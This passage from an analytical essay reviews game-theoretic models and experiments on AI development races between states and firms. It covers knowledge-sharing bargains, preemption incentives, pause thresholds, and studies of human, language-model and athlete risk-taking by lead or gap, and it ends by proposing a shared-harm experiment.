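A leader can also trade its knowledge for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager model this in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two states build up units of AI knowledge through research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Each unit brings immediate benefits, and any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

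Under the proposed bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share, or if the follower does any research, the deal ends and both go back to competing. Both states gain from fewer accidents, since only the leader experiments and the follower receives technology that the leader has already tested.

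If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a large gap prevents a race, because a distant follower either accepts the deal or gives up. If the benefits are larger, a follower may want to race however far behind it is. The leader then agrees to share only if the follower is close enough to threaten it, and the follower agrees only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it would win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their example, the two sides reach a deal only when the gap is two units, because a follower one unit behind prefers to race and a leader three or more units ahead refuses to share.

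Higher stakes can make such a deal easier. If the cost of losing in that example falls from 4 to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race and will not share, whatever the size of the gap. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, there is no deal at any gap, however high the stakes.

By this reasoning, a publication that moves the follower from three units behind to two could make a bargain possible, and one that moves it from two to one could end a bargain that already exists. But the size of a publication matters less than the fact that it comes without conditions. In the model, the leader's transfers continue only while the follower holds back. The follower can read a paper and keep racing, and nobody can take the paper back. If journals regularly gave the follower what the leader would have shared, the leader would have nothing left to withhold. The researcher's method is the sort of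 thing the leader might have traded. Like a transfer, though, publication can make the follower safer, because a follower with a tested method has less need to run dangerous experiments of its own.

Money is often a poor substitute for knowledge in these bargains. A follower that receives a single large payment can then resume racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the gap widens as it makes discoveries, and eventually it has no reason to keep paying. A follower that expects this may never agree. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to make a credible threat to race, and that threat makes the leader keep its word.

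Stafford and Trager also let each side cheat in secret. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries and expects a transfer on a fixed schedule. Deals are still possible in both versions for some parameter values, although in the second the follower cannot tell an honest leader that has run out of discoveries to share from one that has broken its promise.

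Stafford and Trager's historical example of a middling gap is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Emery-Xu and colleagues had used to illustrate a large one. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Because researchers can fit the same treaty to different gaps, it is a weak test of either model. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A leader that shares one technology to prevent the spread of another has to be able to keep the two separate, which may be harder with AI methods than with reactors.

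### Two models of racing between states

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about waiting. Two equal players each decide whether to deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the second player gets nothing, the two payoffs are:

- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
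- for the other player, −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect that choice. A player prefers to go first once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 500. Each player will deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Doubling D raises its upper end to 262.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

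The problem gets worse when a player believes it is safer than its rival. If it thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 79 percent, its threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because going first now also seems to protect the world.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, its rival deploys at once and with the same danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival may wait too, so waiting can prevent the disaster, and a higher hazard encourages restraint. Tan's argument is strongest for a player that is certain its rival is about to deploy, and it weakens as the player becomes less certain.

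The players in Tan's equations are equal, so Tan discusses a gap between them only in words. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the threat and wait until deployment was worth the risk. Near the end of the race, however, a follower that saw the leader about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system first. A publication that brought the follower within reach of deployment would take away the time in which the leader could safely wait, but Tan gives no formula for how large the gap has to be.

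In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state pauses instead of racing if the cost of a disaster, C, is high enough compared with the benefit of winning. The table shows how high C has to be for each state at several margins, calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with their uncertainty parameter at 0.1. "Always" means any C of zero or more is enough.

| Margin | Leader, if the follower pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader pauses | Follower, if the leader races |
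|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always | Always | 4.14 | 18.60 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | 3.93 | 17.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

As the gap narrows, the leader becomes harder to persuade to pause, because it has more to lose by doing so. The follower becomes easier to persuade. When it is far behind, it has more to gain by racing, because a pause would leave it almost certain to lose.

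The effect of the researcher's paper therefore depends on C. When C is below 3.93, the leader pauses and the follower races at both margins. This is the Subversion case, in which the paper raises the risk from 0.4 to 2.7 percent. Between 3.93 and 4.14, the paper makes the follower pause as well, and the risk falls from 0.4 percent to zero. Above 4.14, both states pause with or without the paper. The paper helps only in the very narrow middle range, so in this model publication usually adds risk or changes nothing.

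If further publications brought the states level, any C between 1.59 and 8.86 would put them in a coordination game, where the risk could be either zero or 15 percent. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's decision to pause doesn't depend on what it expects its rival to do, but in a tie it does. The strongest argument in these models for preserving a lead, even when both sides fear disaster, is that a leader far enough ahead can slow down without having to trust its rival.

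## What experiments show about leading, trailing and risk

People often confuse two hypotheses about competition. The *closeness hypothesis* is that competitors take more risks when the gap between them is small, and the *position hypothesis* is that they take more risks when they are behind. The 2016 model fits the closeness hypothesis, since its leader cuts precautions as its lead shrinks, while the idea that followers gamble is a form of the position hypothesis. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the gap narrows from three steps to one and nobody overtakes.

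| Hypothesis | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | More risk | More risk |
| Position, in proportion to the gap | More risk | Less risk |
| Position, depending only on who is ahead | No change | No change |

A leader that takes more risk as its lead shrinks fits both of the first two rows, which differ only in how the follower behaves. The publication argument depends only on the leader's column, so researchers have to measure leaders separately from followers. If a study estimates one effect of position for everyone, that estimate may reflect only how followers behave.

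Such a study can also miss the effect of closeness. In a two-player race, one player is ahead by as much as the other is behind. If a small gap makes both more reckless, the two changes largely cancel out in a regression that includes only how far ahead each player is. To detect the effect of closeness, the regression must also include the size of the gap, regardless of who is ahead.

Another difficulty is that players who take risks move faster and so tend to end up ahead, which can make leading look like a cause of risk-taking. Assigning the gap between players at random avoids this.

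### Paired players in an AI race

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed.

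Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, 1.4 units more for Unsafe than for Safe, whatever the rival did. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that participant's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

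The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent and those facing 60 percent both chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice between six lotteries, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

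Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient is 0.640 in one version of the regression and 0.607 in another that also accounts for each participant's first move. A coefficient of about 0.6 would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to roughly 65 percent. Part of this association may arise because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In a separate regression that allows for such differences, the coefficient is only 0.28 and falls just short of significance.

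The evidence on position is weaker. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, the coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) in the regression that accounts for the first move. That would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 43 percent. When the regression leaves out the first move, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant.

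These figures apply only after mutual Safe play. The regression includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of position depend on what the participant did in the previous round. The term is positive (0.466 or 0.448) and more than cancels the negative effect for a participant who has just chosen Unsafe. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the effect of one extra step of lead in each situation. The study does not report these sums or test whether the last three rows differ from zero.

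| Previous round | First move left out | First move included |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

When the researchers estimated a single effect for all situations, it was slightly positive, meaning that participants who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe. The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The positive effects could arise because habitual risk-takers get ahead and keep taking risks, which would not show that leading makes anyone reckless. But the same problem makes it hard to be sure that falling behind makes people reckless. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

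Even if the position effect is real, the payoffs could explain it. A participant who was sure to lose gained 1.4 units from each Unsafe move and risked nothing, because only winners could suffer a setback. For a participant who was sure to win, each additional Unsafe move in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent added about 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. Somebody who cared only about money would therefore have played Safe when sure to win and Unsafe when sure to lose, without any fear of losing the race.

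In the experiment, the risk falls only on the winner, so a participant can avoid it by losing. This is also the biggest difference from the 2016 model, in which a disaster harms the loser too, as a global disaster would harm a developer who came second. When the maximum risk is 90 percent and both participants always choose Unsafe, each expects 6.8 units from an average race. If one of them instead plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards, that participant finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk and expects 16.6 units.

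The experiment does not test closeness in any case. Its regressions include how far ahead or behind a participant was, but not the size of the gap regardless of who led. After mutual Safe play, where the position effect is clearest, a pure closeness effect would largely cancel out. The data are public, so anyone could add the missing variable as an easy first check of the closeness hypothesis, though the risk in the experiment is still private.

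### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game in two-player races in August 2026. The models' average behaviour varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with a human average of 56 percent.

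To find out what the models responded to, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor on each model's choices. The gap between the players accounted for 44 percent of the predictive weight for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, 13 to 27 percent for the three Gemini models, 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Claude Opus 5, compared with 14 percent for humans. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two players that always make the same choice never open a gap, so these races could not show how Opus would respond to one.

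To find out whether leaders or trailing players chose Unsafe more often, which predictive weights don't show, Pham and colleagues compared them in races of three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe. In some races, the researchers also told the model that it was cautious or willing to take risks.

| Model and instruction | Leader | Middle | Last |
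|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instruction | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderately risk-seeking | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, strongly risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instruction | 84% | 85% | 87% |

With no instruction, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the position hypothesis predicts. When told to seek risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from selection, because players that have often chosen Unsafe are more likely to be ahead. The same problem affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano barely responded to position.

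The instructions mattered far more than position did. Moving from the most cautious instruction to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Group size had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so even the rise from 16 to 27 percent may have little to do with the number of rivals.

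It is also doubtful whether the models could follow the race. In a comprehension test, another, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those that required it to update the state of the game. The seven others might have done better, but a model has to track the gap to respond to it sensibly. These results are best read as a warning about simulations that use language models in place of developers, since the choice of model and a sentence in the prompt can determine the result.

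### Athletes with a rival close by

Sport offers better evidence on closeness, because officials measure the gaps precisely and professionals have strong reasons to respond to them. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, studied 130 World Cup races in biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. Athletes who ski hard just before they shoot gain time but tend to miss more targets, and each miss brings a penalty. When athletes ski the last section before the final shooting round one standard deviation faster (about three seconds in one men's race), they have roughly 6 percent more misses.

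The study controls for each athlete's rank in the race to separate closeness to rivals from position. An athlete with one rival less than five seconds ahead skis about 0.20 standard deviations faster than one with no rival that close. With one rival less than five seconds behind, the difference is only 0.05. Speed is also 0.018 standard deviations higher for each second closer the nearest rival ahead is, and 0.007 higher for each second closer the nearest rival behind is.

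A leader has rivals only behind it, so the smaller estimate, for rivals behind, is the relevant one for the publication argument. Its sign matches the 2016 model's prediction, but it is tiny. Combined with the estimate for shooting, it implies that having a pursuer ten seconds closer is associated with about 0.4 percent more missed shots. The larger estimate, for rivals ahead, may partly reflect slipstream, since an athlete close behind another meets less wind. Gürtler and colleagues doubt this because the effect is stronger in the fourth lap than in the third, while slipstream should help equally in both.

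They also present a model in which trailing competitors take less risk as the gap widens, and leaders do too if the gap is small to begin with. This closeness pattern arises because extra speed is most likely to change the result when competitors are nearly level. Trailing competitors in this model still work faster than they would without a prize.

Results from weightlifting differ on the effect of a close pursuer. Genakos and Pagliero, whose results on rank support the position hypothesis, also compared athletes who had close rivals both just ahead and just behind, the usual situation, with those who had a close rival on only one side. Athletes attempted 1.2 kilograms more if only the rival just ahead was close, and 1.2 kilograms less if only the rival just behind was close. Having a close pursuer but no close rival ahead was therefore associated with more caution, the opposite of what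 the 2016 model predicts for a leader.

The likely reason is that caution protects a weightlifter's position, because a modest lift that succeeds adds to the athlete's score and an ambitious one that fails adds nothing. In the 2016 model, by contrast, a leader that takes more precautions slows down and may be overtaken. Biathlon falls between the two, since skiing faster keeps a pursuer away but missing a target lets the pursuer catch up. Whether a close follower makes a leader reckless may therefore depend on whether caution or risk better protects the lead. An AI developer whose customers would leave after a serious accident is in a position more like the weightlifter's.

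Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes took more risk, by attempting heavier weights, when more than half of the field was within 10 kilograms of them, even though a lone pursuer made them take less. Attempted weight rose most from first place to second and from third to fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. This suggests that prizes matter too. A developer might likewise respond more strongly to losing first place than to losing the same amount of ground elsewhere.

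In laboratory contests, experimenters can set the size of the lead. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) describes a contest in which two players simultaneously choose between a safe strategy and a risky one. Its model predicts that their choices depend on the size of the lead and on how closely the outcomes of their gambles are correlated, and laboratory subjects mostly behaved as predicted. Correlation matters because the leader stays ahead if both players gamble and their gambles turn out the same way. Two AI developers that use the same risky method might be in that position.

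Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) reports an experiment closer to technological competition, in which players competed in a repeated patent race without knowing how the technology would develop. Fernández Domingos and Han cite it as a rare experiment on repeated technological races.

In both sports, a missed target or a dropped bar hurts only the athlete who took the risk, and it usually helps rivals. So although these studies give some support to both hypotheses, they cannot show how competitors would behave if one competitor's failure ruined everyone.

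### A test with shared harm

An experiment could test the 2016 model's claim directly by assigning the margin at random and making disasters hit both players. It could, for example, use the race with luck from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with known capabilities and decisiveness set to 10. A safe win would earn 100 points and a safe loss 50, so enmity would be 0.5.

In one version, a disaster leaves both players with nothing. In the other, the winner loses its points and the loser keeps 50. Enmity has to be below 1 for this comparison, because at 1 the loser gets nothing anyway and the two versions are identical. The table gives the equilibrium safety levels calculated from these payoffs.

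| Who a disaster harms | Leader, margin 0.5 | Leader, margin 0.3 | Follower, margin 0.5 | Follower, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Only the winner | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The smaller margin makes the leader less careful in both versions, but the predicted drop in care is 0.27 with shared harm and only 0.14 with private harm. When harm is shared, the loser depends on the winner's precautions, so losing to a careless rival is worse and each player gives up more safety to avoid it. If the model is right, experiments with private risk will tend to underestimate how strongly leaders respond to their margin.

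The follower's choices would help distinguish the two hypotheses. The version of the model with shared harm predicts that the follower also becomes less careful as the gap closes, while the position hypothesis predicts more care.

To imitate a publication, the experimenter could let every pair choose once at a margin of 0.5, then divide the pairs at random into three groups. In the first group, the follower gains 0.2 in capability. In the second, both players gain 0.2, which leaves the margin unchanged, and in the third, neither player gains. Everyone then chooses again. If leaders cut their precautions in the second group as well as the first, those in the second would be reacting to news of progress rather than to a smaller lead. Players should get a new partner for each race, since those who meet repeatedly might learn to cooperate.

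The experiment does not need to be large. If leaders' safety levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 and leaders respond half as strongly as the model predicts, about 80 pairs per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first and third groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. The main regressions in the 2026 human experiment used 172 pairs.
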